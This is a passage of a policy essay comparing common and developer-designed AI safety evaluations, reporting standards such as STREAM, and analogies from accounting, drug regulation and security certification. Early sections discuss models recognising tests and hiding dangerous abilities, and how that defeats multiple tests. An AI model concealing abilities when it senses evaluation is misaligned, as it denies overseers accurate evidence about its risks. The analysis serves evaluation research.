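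A developer has two advantages in dealing with models that may detect tests. It can build tests from its customers' real conversations, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary use because they began as ordinary use. It can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that the model has detected a possible test, as Anthropic did in its audits. Li and colleagues, who had to assemble their examples of real use from public sources, note that outsiders cannot examine the internal activity of closed models.

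These advantages are probably the best reason to have developers design tests of behaviour. But the advantages come from access, much of which a company could share with evaluators who work inside it. Customers' conversations would be the hardest to share because of privacy.

### Five tests or one

Even a good test misses some dangers, and if all developers use the same test, they will tend to miss the same ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a similar reason for inviting outsiders to test the company's models, expressing the hope that their assessments will "protect against blind spots".

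Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and any single test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five use one shared test, and it finds the ability either in every model or in none, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it. If each developer uses its own test and the errors are independent, that chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Separate tests also raise the chance that at least one developer misses the danger, from 20% with a shared test to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so the case for variety is weaker than it first appears.

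| Developers that miss the danger | One shared test | Five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 33% |
| One | 0% | 41% |
| Two, three or four | 0% | 26% |
| All five | 20% | 0.03% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

On average one developer misses the danger in both cases, so variety alone spreads the mistakes out without reducing their number. Whether that is good depends on how the harm would come about. If a criminal needs just one unprotected model, the shared test is better, because the chance that no such model exists is 80% with a shared test and 33% with separate ones. If the worst outcome is that nobody notices the danger, separate tests are far better, because a developer that finds it can warn the others.

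The warning helps only if the other developers look for the same danger in their own models, and the obvious way is to borrow the test that found it. If every model takes all five tests from the start, the chance of missing the danger in any given model falls from 20% to 0.03%. Variety therefore helps most when developers exchange their tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do when OpenAI ran its tests on Claude models.

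When developers exchange tests, they have to run more evaluations and they get more false alarms. Five models and five tests require 25 evaluations instead of five. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, five independent tests will flag it at least once 23% of the time. Somebody must then find out which alarms are real, or companies will learn to ignore them.

Once every model takes the same five tests, the developers have a common set of tests, even if they don't call it that. A standards body could get the same protection by commissioning five tests that really differed. The advantage of letting developers design their own tests is that they may think of some that no committee would.

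In practice, five tests will give much less protection than 0.03% suggests, because real tests tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose that 10% of the time the model recognises any test it faces and hides the danger, so all five tests miss it. Suppose also that the tests' other errors are independent, and that each test still misses the danger 20% of the time overall. The five tests then all miss the danger about 10% of the time. Two tests would already bring the figure down to 11%, and adding more tests with the same weakness cannot bring it below 10%. Even if the model recognises the tests and hides the danger only 1% of the time, all five miss it about 1% of the time, roughly thirty times the figure for independent tests.

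Recognition of benchmarks is a plausible common cause, since the models Li and colleagues studied recognised many different ones. Evaluators can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. If Anthropic's benchmarks missed something important, METR could easily have missed it too.

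The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes two kinds of third-party assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch careless work and unjustified claims, but it is much less likely to catch a danger that the developer's tests could not detect.

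More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for this kind of independence on 18 September 2026. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they call on every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and to encourage these evaluators to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

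Several of their other conditions would also make errors more independent. Companies should not own their evaluators or make payment depend on the findings. They should not retaliate against an evaluator for choosing a reasonable method that produces an unflattering result. They should also give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive customer data, so that evaluators don't have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

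The letter is better evidence for using many tests than for letting developers design them, because its signatories want outsiders to choose their own methods. They also want to standardise the conditions under which evaluators work, and cite an existing standard for this, AEF-1.

Cotra, who works at METR, offers another reason to let methods vary for now. She argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell whether more powerful models would work against human control, and she wants outside investigators to try a wide range of approaches and publish as much of their evidence as they can. If a standards body fixed one test today, every developer might rely on a bad guess. Yet Cotra also expects that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. Her case for experimenting first is convincing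 for loss of control but weaker for cyberattacks, where evaluators already have a clear test of whether a model can reach a protected file on a practice network.

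## The case for common reporting with a free choice of tests

A developer can follow a common rule about what it discloses and still design its own tests. Under this middle position, every model report would include the same kinds of information about each evaluation, such as the threat it addresses, the version of the model tested, and how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the ability being tested. The CONSORT guidelines in medicine work similarly. They list what researchers must report about a clinical trial but leave the choice of treatment to them.

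The main attraction of common reporting is that it takes little staff time. In the earlier example, a common test took 200 or 400 of a developer's 600 specialist days. A reporting rule mostly requires staff to write down what they have already done, which leaves them more time to look for dangers. If developers have to report every set-up they tried, the rule can also make it harder to choose a flattering one.

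### STREAM, a checklist for biology and chemistry

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone build a weapon. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Of the eight authors, one is independent and the others come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the think tank GovAI and Stanford. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies.

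| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The type of attacker and attack that the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and how they checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active, and any attempts to get around them |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
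| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of tests. For instance, one set is for tests that people grade and another is for tests that a model grades, while multiple-choice tests need neither.

Each criterion lists minimum requirements and further details. A report earns half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements, a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer can't earn credit by referring readers to the paper that introduced the benchmark.

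One criterion is how well a test can show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. The table shows how this criterion applies to three versions of an invented report entry.

| Entry in the report | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 47% on our laboratory troubleshooting test." | 0 | Readers can't tell whether 47% is reassuring |
| The same, plus "A low score is strong evidence that a model cannot guide a novice through this work." | 0.5 | Readers know what the test can show, but not what counts as low |
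| The same, plus "We count a score under 55% as low, because biology students average 55%. We chose this limit before we ran the test." | 1 | Readers know the limit, the reason for it and when the developer set it |

If the developer had chosen the limit after seeing the score, it would still earn the full point by admitting it. Readers would then know to be suspicious of the limit.

A report can therefore earn full marks for a bad test. For example, half the questions in the invented test might concern techniques that no attacker would need. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, because STREAM assesses only whether a report gives outsiders enough information to find such flaws. They warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. But they consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

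STREAM also gives some protection against selective reporting. Developers must give the results of any major variations they tried, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they tried none. But graders can only score evaluations that appear in the report, so a developer could leave out a whole test because it disliked the result and lose no points. Pre-registration would help. The developer would tell the public or a credible outsider beforehand which results would change its conclusion. STREAM only requires developers to report whether they did this.

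The criteria are meant to keep the work manageable, and their developers found that a few sentences were often enough when they wrote sample answers. Outsiders can also use the criteria to grade published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does this for three reports from spring 2025.

### From a checklist to a searchable record

Two other proposals have confusingly similar names. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a one-page summary of all of a model's evaluations. They reviewed 68 papers and found three kinds of problem with evaluation reports: others can't repeat the tests, readers can't find or understand the results, and nobody has to answer for the claims. Their card lists the benchmark, metric, score and prompting style for each ability, with space for safety tests and outside assessments. They also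 want developers to name a team to respond to disputed results.

The format makes gaps easy to see. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not determine the metric for any of them. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found one safety score averaged over six datasets, which could hide a poor result on any one of them. But the card has no field for the budget or for human performance, so a biologist would learn less about a particular test from the card than from a report that followed STREAM.

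People still have to read these documents one at a time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a machine-readable record, with each piece of information in a labelled field so that software can search and compare it. The software gathers most of the information from existing databases, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and files each score under the exact benchmark, subset and metric. It then shows whether important settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same evaluation give different results.

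The record can therefore reveal problems that no single report would show. For example, three organisations published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that looked unremarkable individually but ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

A machine-readable record can also include the result of every attempt, which lets readers recalculate a score. In the cyber test described earlier, the model succeeded in 25% of its attempts but solved 60% of the tasks at least once. If one developer reported the first kind of figure for its model and another reported the second kind for its own, software could use the records to calculate both figures for both models. Readers with only the written reports would know that the scoring rules differed but could not correct for the difference.

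| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chemical and biological benchmarks | All evaluations of one model | Published benchmark results for 5,816 models |
| Who fills it in | The developer | The developer | Mostly software |
| What readers get | Detailed answers, which they can grade | A one-page summary | A searchable record with warnings |
| Main weakness | Slow to read and compare | Little detail about each test | Little to compare if only one organisation ran a test |

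The last weakness matters most for a system in which developers choose their own tests. Of the nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs in the database, 98.2% had results from only one party. The software can't flag a disagreement when there is only one result, and a developer's private test will usually have only one. The record also depends on what people publish, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer.

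### Fixed scoring, flexible prompting

The guidance *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, calls for more than disclosure. It separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring "should always be comparable", which means evaluators should use the same criteria and graders for every model. Otherwise a strict grader could make one model look worse than another that gave equally good answers.

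Evaluators may vary prompts and settings between models to find each model's best performance, since a model confused by one prompt might do much better with another. If they want to see how models respond to the same prompt, they should keep it fixed.

To stop this freedom from inflating scores, the Network advises evaluators to split the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Without the split, they might choose a prompt that happens to suit the questions used for the final score. The Network also advises them to record every change and its effect.

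The split makes the final score less precise. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions and the evaluators keep 50 for the final score. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the full test. Evaluators who want both a tailored prompt and a precise score need a longer test.

The Network's rule on scoring also helps only when the models take the same test, because two developers can't use the same answer key for different questions. The Network's guidance therefore supports letting developers choose their prompts and settings more than it supports letting them choose their tasks.

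The guidance is also narrow. It builds on NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations and covers existing tests that software can grade, most of which measure capability. The Network leaves out tests of safeguards and behaviour, uplift studies and evaluations of agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks), although it thinks many of the same practices apply to agents. These excluded evaluations provide much of the evidence that developers rely on when they decide whether to release a model. The guidance also gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results.

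Other groups are working on some of the gaps. The AI Security Institute says Network members intend to agree on practices for agents next. NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations.

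Interpretation may be the hardest gap to fill, because two developers could agree on every fact in a report and still disagree about whether to release the model. NTI (2026), a security organisation, has convened a working group with Concordia AI on how biological findings should inform decisions about safeguards and release. NTI warns in its project overview that none of the usual evaluations directly measures biological risk. For example, a test might show that a model can plan an experiment without showing that a novice could carry it out.

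### Evidence before audits

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing for loss of control. She finds companies' claims about this risk too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Before auditors can enforce a standard, people need to know how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well that works, so she wants much more evidence published first.

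She expects developers themselves to benefit. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems, but they find too little detail to copy the methods. Private exchanges between competitors are difficult for social and legal reasons. Public evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help write standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from fast progress, so they might balance safety and speed differently. And if evaluators had to show their evidence, companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

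This is a good argument for openness but a weaker one for a fixed form. To write a useful form, people need to know which details matter. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemistry and biology partly because there seemed to be more agreement there than in many other fields about which levels of capability are dangerous. A checklist for loss of control written today might omit the detail that later proves decisive, and a developer that completed it could still call itself transparent. A short list of compulsory items, along with as much raw evidence as a developer can safely publish, would fit Cotra's argument better.

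Even METR, Cotra's own organisation, left its prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face incident, though it included an appendix on its methods. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### What developers should keep secret

Biological evaluations are harder to publish because an attacker could learn from a detailed report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from these evaluations into three levels.

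| Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the models tested, the main findings and the limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and elicitation techniques |
| Only those who need it to deal with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets |

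Keeping elicitation techniques private is a problem for common reporting because readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted these details to be public, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation and a general description of their approach.

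The right level of disclosure can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a mistaken claim could lead to a release without enough protection, and the details of tests that a model really failed are less useful to an attacker.

The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is harmless, whereas the Canadian AI Safety Institute favors openness by default. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the institute asks evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold sensitive details that could do harm or spoil the test, a practice it calls selective disclosure. It says they should at least state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings,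 the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous data, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that might leak into a model's training data.

The Canadian default seems better for a reporting standard, because under it evaluators publish a detail unless there is a good reason to withhold it. The Forum's members are developers, so its caution also spares them some scrutiny. But publishing details can be dangerous, and readers can't tell from a gap in a report whether the missing detail would have helped a terrorist or embarrassed the company.

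STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. How reassuring the statement is depends on what it covers. A statement that the body read the prompts and thinks the developer tried hard enough is much more reassuring than one that only confirms it received them.

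### Can readers compare two well-documented results?

The main objection to common reporting is that two fully documented results can still be impossible to compare. Suppose Developer A's model scores 62% on a multiple-choice virology test, and Developer B's model scores 41% on a test that requires written laboratory plans. Both reports earn full marks under STREAM, but a regulator still can't tell from the scores which model to examine first.

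OpenAI similarly changed a public test for its o3 model, converting the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such changes can improve a test if the developer documents them well. But even with perfect documentation, readers would not know what o3 would have scored on the original version or how it compares with models that took that version.

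How much documentation helps depends on what differs between the tests.

| What differs | What a reader can do with full documentation |
|---|---|
| The scoring rule | Recalculate both scores, if the results of individual attempts are available |
| The budget | Compare the models at a budget that both developers tried, if there is one |
| The prompts and harness | Judge which model had more help, but usually not how much difference it made |
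| The tasks | Compare each model with people who took the same test |

Human scores on each test can help a regulator interpret the models' scores. If expert virologists average 75% on Developer A's test and 30% on Developer B's, then only B's model beats the experts, even though it scored lower than A's. The regulator should probably examine B's model first.

This works only if the two groups of experts are similar. If A's experts had a whole day and a bonus for good answers, while B's had an hour and no reason to try, their averages would mean different things. STREAM makes developers disclose these conditions but doesn't standardize them. Developers could agree on how to recruit, pay and time the experts and still write their own tests, which would make results easier to compare with fairly little effort. The method also stops working once models improve so much that both easily beat the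 experts, because the comparison then can't show which model is more capable.

All of this takes skill and time. With a common test, a standards body decides once how to make results comparable, but with common reporting every reader has to work it out for each pair of reports. Reuel and colleagues point out that the people who have to interpret results are often the least able to do it. Their software helps by rewriting its technical warnings in plain language for officials, but it can't determine how much harder one developer's private test is than another's.

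Common reporting is much more useful for checking a single developer than for comparing two. A safety institute can use it to check whether Developer B's safeguards match that developer's own evidence. But if two developers have promised to stay below the same level of capability, the institute has to decide whether 62% on one test and 41% on another fall on the same side of that level, and even two excellent reports may not be enough to tell.

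## When an adequate shared standard beats better incompatible ones

Whether a common format justifies some loss of quality depends on how much people gain from comparing results, and on how easily they could do so without it. Economists have studied the same trade-off since the 1980s in telephones, computers and video players, where a buyer may have to choose between a better machine and one that works with everybody else's.

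### Why a format gains value as others adopt it

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, analysed products that become more useful to each buyer as more people buy them. This can happen directly, as with a telephone, which is useless unless other people have one. It can also happen indirectly, as when programmers write more software for a popular computer, or when the owner of a popular car finds mechanics and spare parts more easily. Economists call both network effects.

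An evaluation format could benefit in each of these ways. If five developers share a format, people can compare results across ten pairs of developers, and a sixth developer raises that to 15. Programmers have more reason to build good tools for a format that many developers use. Outside evaluators are like the mechanics, in that the more companies use a format, the easier it is to find an evaluator who knows its quirks.

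In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay the product's basic value plus a bonus that grows with the size of its network. Two companies' customers form a single network if the products are compatible and separate networks if they are not, so compatibility gives every buyer a larger bonus. Total sales are therefore higher when all products are compatible than when only some are.

Companies may still resist a shared standard. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it, because they would lose customers to smaller rivals. Small firms tend to favour compatibility, sometimes even when it leaves society worse off. A developer whose tests every evaluator already knows could have the same reason to oppose a common format, and a newcomer could have reason to support a poor one. So a company's support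 for a standard is weak evidence that the standard is good.

Even as a group, companies have less reason to want compatibility than society does, because their customers keep part of the gain. In an invented example, switching to a common format costs each of five developers $2 million and saves each of them $1.5 million, while regulators and other outsiders save $10 million in total. The switch saves $17.5 million overall and costs $10 million, but each developer loses $500,000. Because a standard needs the agreement of everyone who is to use it, Katz and Shapiro conclude that sharing the costs would help. In this example, outsiders could pay the developers' losses and still keep most of their savings.

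The opposite problem can arise when only some companies join. Because they ignore the harm to those left out, they may agree on a standard that benefits them but does more harm than good overall. A format that suited three leading labs and shut out the rest could have this effect.

### Getting stuck, or switching too soon

Once people have invested in a format, a better one may fail to replace it. Farrell and Saloner (1986) show in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when users switch gradually, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. If each user waits for others to go first, the old format stays in use longer than it should, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

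A safety institute with three years of scores on an old cyber test would face this problem. The first developer to adopt a better test could no longer compare its new model with its rivals' models or its own earlier ones, so it might reasonably wait, as might everyone else.

Farrell and Saloner also describe "excess momentum", in which users adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the harm to people left with the old one. If most developers moved to a new test, the past results of those that stayed with the old one would become much less useful for comparison.

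A whole industry can also settle on an inferior format at the start. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that economists still dispute the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. They find little systematic evidence about which ways of reaching compatibility work best. The risk of settling too early strengthens Cotra's case for experimenting before anyone standardizes a test for loss of control.

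### Converters between rival formats

Users can sometimes avoid the choice by using a converter, which lets one system work with material made for another, as when a word processor opens a rival's files. Farrell and Simcoe list several advantages of converters: everyone keeps the system they prefer, nobody has to wait for a committee, and whoever benefits from the conversion usually pays for it.

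But conversion often loses something, as when someone opens a document in the wrong program. Converters can also be unreliable. Farrell and Simcoe mention device drivers, which translate between an operating system and equipment such as printers, and which many people believe are the most common cause of system failures.

The owner of a format can also obstruct conversion. Atari built a converter to let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console, but Nintendo used its rights over an encryption chip to block it. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. They also found that converters can make matters worse overall. For example, a rough converter could remove the pressure to agree on a standard that would have served everyone better.

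A developer can obstruct translation of its results simply by publishing less, whether or not it has a good reason for secrecy.

Common reporting makes it easier to translate between labs' evaluations. Farrell and Simcoe describe how standards committees that cannot agree on everything settle for a "framework", which standardizes the parts they can compromise on and lowers the cost of building converters for the rest. A requirement that every report give the budget, scoring rule and results of each attempt would be such a framework.

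### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. There are *n* developers. An evaluation is worth *q* in a developer's own format and *s*, which is less, in the common format. Each pair of developers gives one possible comparison, worth *v*, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible comparisons. These need no translation if everyone uses the common format. With separate formats, somebody has to translate, which takes effort *t* per pair, and nobody will bother if *t* is more than *v*.

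The total value is then:

- with a common format, *ns* + *v* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2
- with separate formats, *nq* + (*v* − *t*) × *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or just *nq* if translation costs more than it is worth

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by *n* shows that the common format is better when

*q* − *s* < min(*v*, *t*) × (*n* − 1)/2

The left side is the quality each developer gives up, and the right side is each developer's equal share of the benefit of easy comparison. The right side uses the smaller of *v* and *t* because the common format either saves people the work of translating or gives them comparisons they would otherwise have done without.

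The table shows this calculation for five developers, with *q* = 10, *s* = 7 and *v* = 5, so the loss of quality, *q* − *s*, is 3.

| Cost of translation per pair (*t*) | Largest loss of quality worth accepting | Total with a common format | Total with separate formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 85 | 90 |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 80 |
| 6, so nobody translates | 10 | 85 | 50 |

The common format is better when the burden of translation is 2 and worse when it is 1. If translation were no burden, no loss of quality would be worth accepting. The case for a common format therefore depends heavily on how large that burden is in AI evaluation, which can't be determined from theory.

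The number of developers also matters, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of developers. If translation takes 2 units of effort per pair, three developers do better with separate formats, four do equally well either way, and five or more do better with a common format.

The model also assumes that somebody wants every comparison. If regulators need only half of them, the largest acceptable loss of quality at *t* = 2 falls from 4 to 2, and separate formats are better again. Since many safety decisions concern a single AI model, this could easily change which option is better.

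### What the model leaves out

Developers could all translate into one reference format, or hub, instead of translating between each pair of formats. Five developers would then need five translations instead of ten, and ten developers would need ten instead of 45. If each translation takes 2 off the total, five developers with separate formats and a hub reach 90, compared with 85 for the common format.

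With a hub, each comparison depends on two translations, and both can introduce errors. If this risk lowers the value of each comparison from 5 to 4, the total drops to 80 and the common format wins after all.

A short common test that every developer runs alongside its own tests would also work as a hub. The cost *t* is then the cost of running the common test, including any work it displaces. As long as the common test's results are good enough for comparison, adding it to the developers' own tests is better than replacing them with it whenever *t* is less than *q* − *s*. If *t* is 2 and the quality loss, *q* − *s*, is 3, developers should keep their own tests and add the common one.

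The quality gap may also widen over time if developers improve their own tests every few months while the common format waits for its next revision. If the gap starts at 3 and grows by 1 a year, the common format in the table's second row is ahead by 5 in the first year, level in the second and behind by 5 in the third. Revising the common format every two years would keep it ahead overall if each revision brought the gap back to 3.

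The most serious omission is the risk of catastrophe. A loss of 3 could mean that every evaluation is slightly less informative, or that there is a 1% chance of missing a danger that does 300 units of harm. The averages are the same, but if the danger could kill thousands of people, the harm would be far more than 300, and a small difference in detection would outweigh a great deal of convenience. But poor comparisons can also lead to catastrophe, because an agency that can't tell which of two models is more dangerous may spend its month examining the wrong one. Accounting for catastrophes therefore raises the value of both comparison and quality, and doesn't automatically favour either side.

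### Company accounts

From 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, required foreign companies with American listings to reconcile their accounts to US accounting rules, known as US GAAP. A company that reported a profit under its home country's rules had to show what the figure would have been under US GAAP. For 25 years this gave American investors a common standard for reading foreign companies' accounts.

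On 15 November 2007 the SEC voted to drop this requirement for companies that used International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which around 100 countries required or allowed by then. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) sets out the rule, which took effect on 4 March 2008. About 140 of roughly 1,100 foreign companies could benefit immediately. To qualify, a company had to state without reservation that it complied with the full international version of IFRS, and its auditor had to agree. Companies that used other rules still had to reconcile.

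The SEC estimated what translation cost. A company's annual filing took about 2,631 hours, and the SEC expected the change to save 5% of that, or 132 hours. It assumed that outside professionals did three quarters of the work at $400 an hour, so each company would save about $39,600 in fees and 33 hours of its own staff's time. Across all types of filing, the SEC put the annual saving in fees at about $5.9 million, though a footnote in the same document gives $4.7 million. Companies that commented, including Diageo and Syngenta, thought these estimates were too low.

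The SEC justified the change partly by arguing that a set of standards becomes more useful to investors as more companies use it, and that a company which reports differently from its competitors may look like an outlier. Israel and Canada, home to about 580 of the foreign companies that filed with the SEC, had already announced moves to IFRS.

It also acknowledged that without the reconciliation, some companies' accounts might drift further from American ones. These companies had chosen the options within IFRS that matched US rules simply to avoid having to explain a difference, and they would lose that incentive. A requirement to reconcile accounts can keep formats closer together, even if few people read the reconciliations.

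Kim, Li and Li (2012), in *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP*, tested whether investors lost useful information when the reconciliation requirement ended. They compared 78 companies that used IFRS with 162 foreign companies that did not, before and after the change. A loss of useful information should have made the 78 companies' shares harder to trade and given better-informed traders an advantage. The researchers found no evidence of either, even among the companies whose profits had differed most between the two sets of rules. None of the 78 kept publishing a reconciliation voluntarily.

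The study covered 78 companies and one year on each side, so it could have missed a modest effect. *Liability of Foreignness* examined American institutional investors' holdings in EU companies listed in the US and reached the opposite conclusion. It concluded that these investors lost valuable information, and that the extra work of interpreting accounts outweighed what companies saved in preparing them. Both results could be true if the harm fell on certain investors and was too small to show in the market as a whole.

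Evidence on the wider adoption of IFRS is more favourable to common standards. *Meta analysis of the Impact of Adoption of IFRS* pools earlier studies and reports that adoption made accounts more comparable, made shares easier to trade and lowered the return that shareholders demanded. But ICAEW's *The Effects of Mandatory IFRS Adoption in the EU*, a review from the British accountants' institute, cautions that the benefits varied between countries and companies. Some countries tightened enforcement at about the same time, which may explain some of the benefits.

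The 2007 decision is also weaker support for a single format than it first seems. American companies kept using US GAAP, so the SEC had two formats side by side with no translation between them. That was a reasonable risk because the boards that set the two standards had been working to bring them closer together, and many investors could read both. Developers' evaluations have not converged nearly as much.

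Financial accounts are also much easier to convert from one standard to another than AI evaluation results. A company's accountants can apply a second set of rules to the same records of what it bought, sold and owed. But an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on another developer's test usually has to run that test.

Giving up translation also leaves everyone dependent on whoever maintains the common standard. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the agency might review the 2007 decision if the international accounting board did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* (2025). He feared that work on climate reporting was drawing money and attention away from accounting, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*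 (2025) reports. Six months later the board's parent foundation was cutting back for lack of money and asking the European Union for more, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026).

### Drug applications

Drug companies used to organise the same evidence differently for each regulator. In November 2000 regulators and industry groups from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on the Common Technical Document, a shared structure for applications to sell a new medicine. The EU and Japan made it compulsory in July 2003, and the American regulator strongly recommended it.

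An application has five parts. One contains administrative papers and differs by region. The other four are common to all regions and cover summaries, the quality of the drug, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The document specifies where companies should put each piece of evidence but not which studies to carry out. Companies had to reorganise their files and regulators had to adapt their reviews, but nobody had to give up a better experiment.

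In the terms used for AI evaluations, this is a reporting standard. It saves a company from rebuilding its application for each region, and reviewers know where to look. Regulators can still reach different decisions. In June 2021 the American regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and six months later the European regulator's expert committee recommended refusing it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the common structure depends on much other agreement. Separate international guidelines cover how to run clinical trials and how to test whether a drug stays stable in storage, so the studies inside the files were already fairly similar, unlike AI developers' tests. Regulators can also demand the underlying data and block a drug's sale. They also have more time to read, since a standard American review takes about ten months, whereas Hassabis would give reviewers of a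 new AI model at most 30 days.

### Security certificates

The Common Criteria, a set of rules for certifying the security of computer products, addressed a problem closer to the one AI evaluators face. In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a secure product to several governments might need a separate evaluation for each. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and other countries joined later.

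The Common Criteria standardised the vocabulary, a catalogue of possible security requirements, the evaluation method and a scale of seven assurance levels. Members recognised each other's certificates up to the fourth level. An evaluation at that level could easily take a vendor a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the vendor could then use one certificate in many markets.

However, the vendor largely chose which security claims the laboratory would check. The level described how thoroughly the laboratory had examined those claims, not how secure the product was. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fourth-level certificate in 2002, but the requirements it was checked against assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. Two products could have certificates at the same level even though their evaluators had checked quite different things, much as two AI developers could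 fill in the same report form for unrelated tests.

Vendors also chose and paid the laboratories. In Farrell and Simcoe's model of certification, a technology's sponsor picks the friendliest certifier that buyers will still believe. If certificates from every member country count equally, a vendor has a reason to look for the most lenient country.

In September 2014 the members narrowed their agreement. After a transition period, they would generally recognise certificates only up to the second level. They made an exception for products evaluated against detailed shared requirements, which governments, vendors and laboratories would write together for that type of product, such as firewalls. Some European countries kept a separate agreement that covers higher levels, which matters especially for smart cards.

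A common vocabulary and scale were therefore not enough for governments to rely on each other's more demanding evaluations. They still trusted results where the examination was fairly simple, where everyone checked the same things, or where a smaller group of countries had more confidence in one another's laboratories. Safety institutes that hope to accept each other's results on AI models may face the same limits.

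Frontier AI models are harder to evaluate than firewalls in one respect. A firewall's maker can list what the product should do, and a laboratory can check each item. An AI model may have a dangerous ability that nobody designed or thought to list, and a new harness can bring it out after the evaluation without any change to the model.

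## How much results differ between evaluators and what translation costs

In the autumn of 2024, three government safety institutes gave the same model the same tests and got different scores. That was when such institutes began to find out how much work translation takes.

### Three institutes and one model

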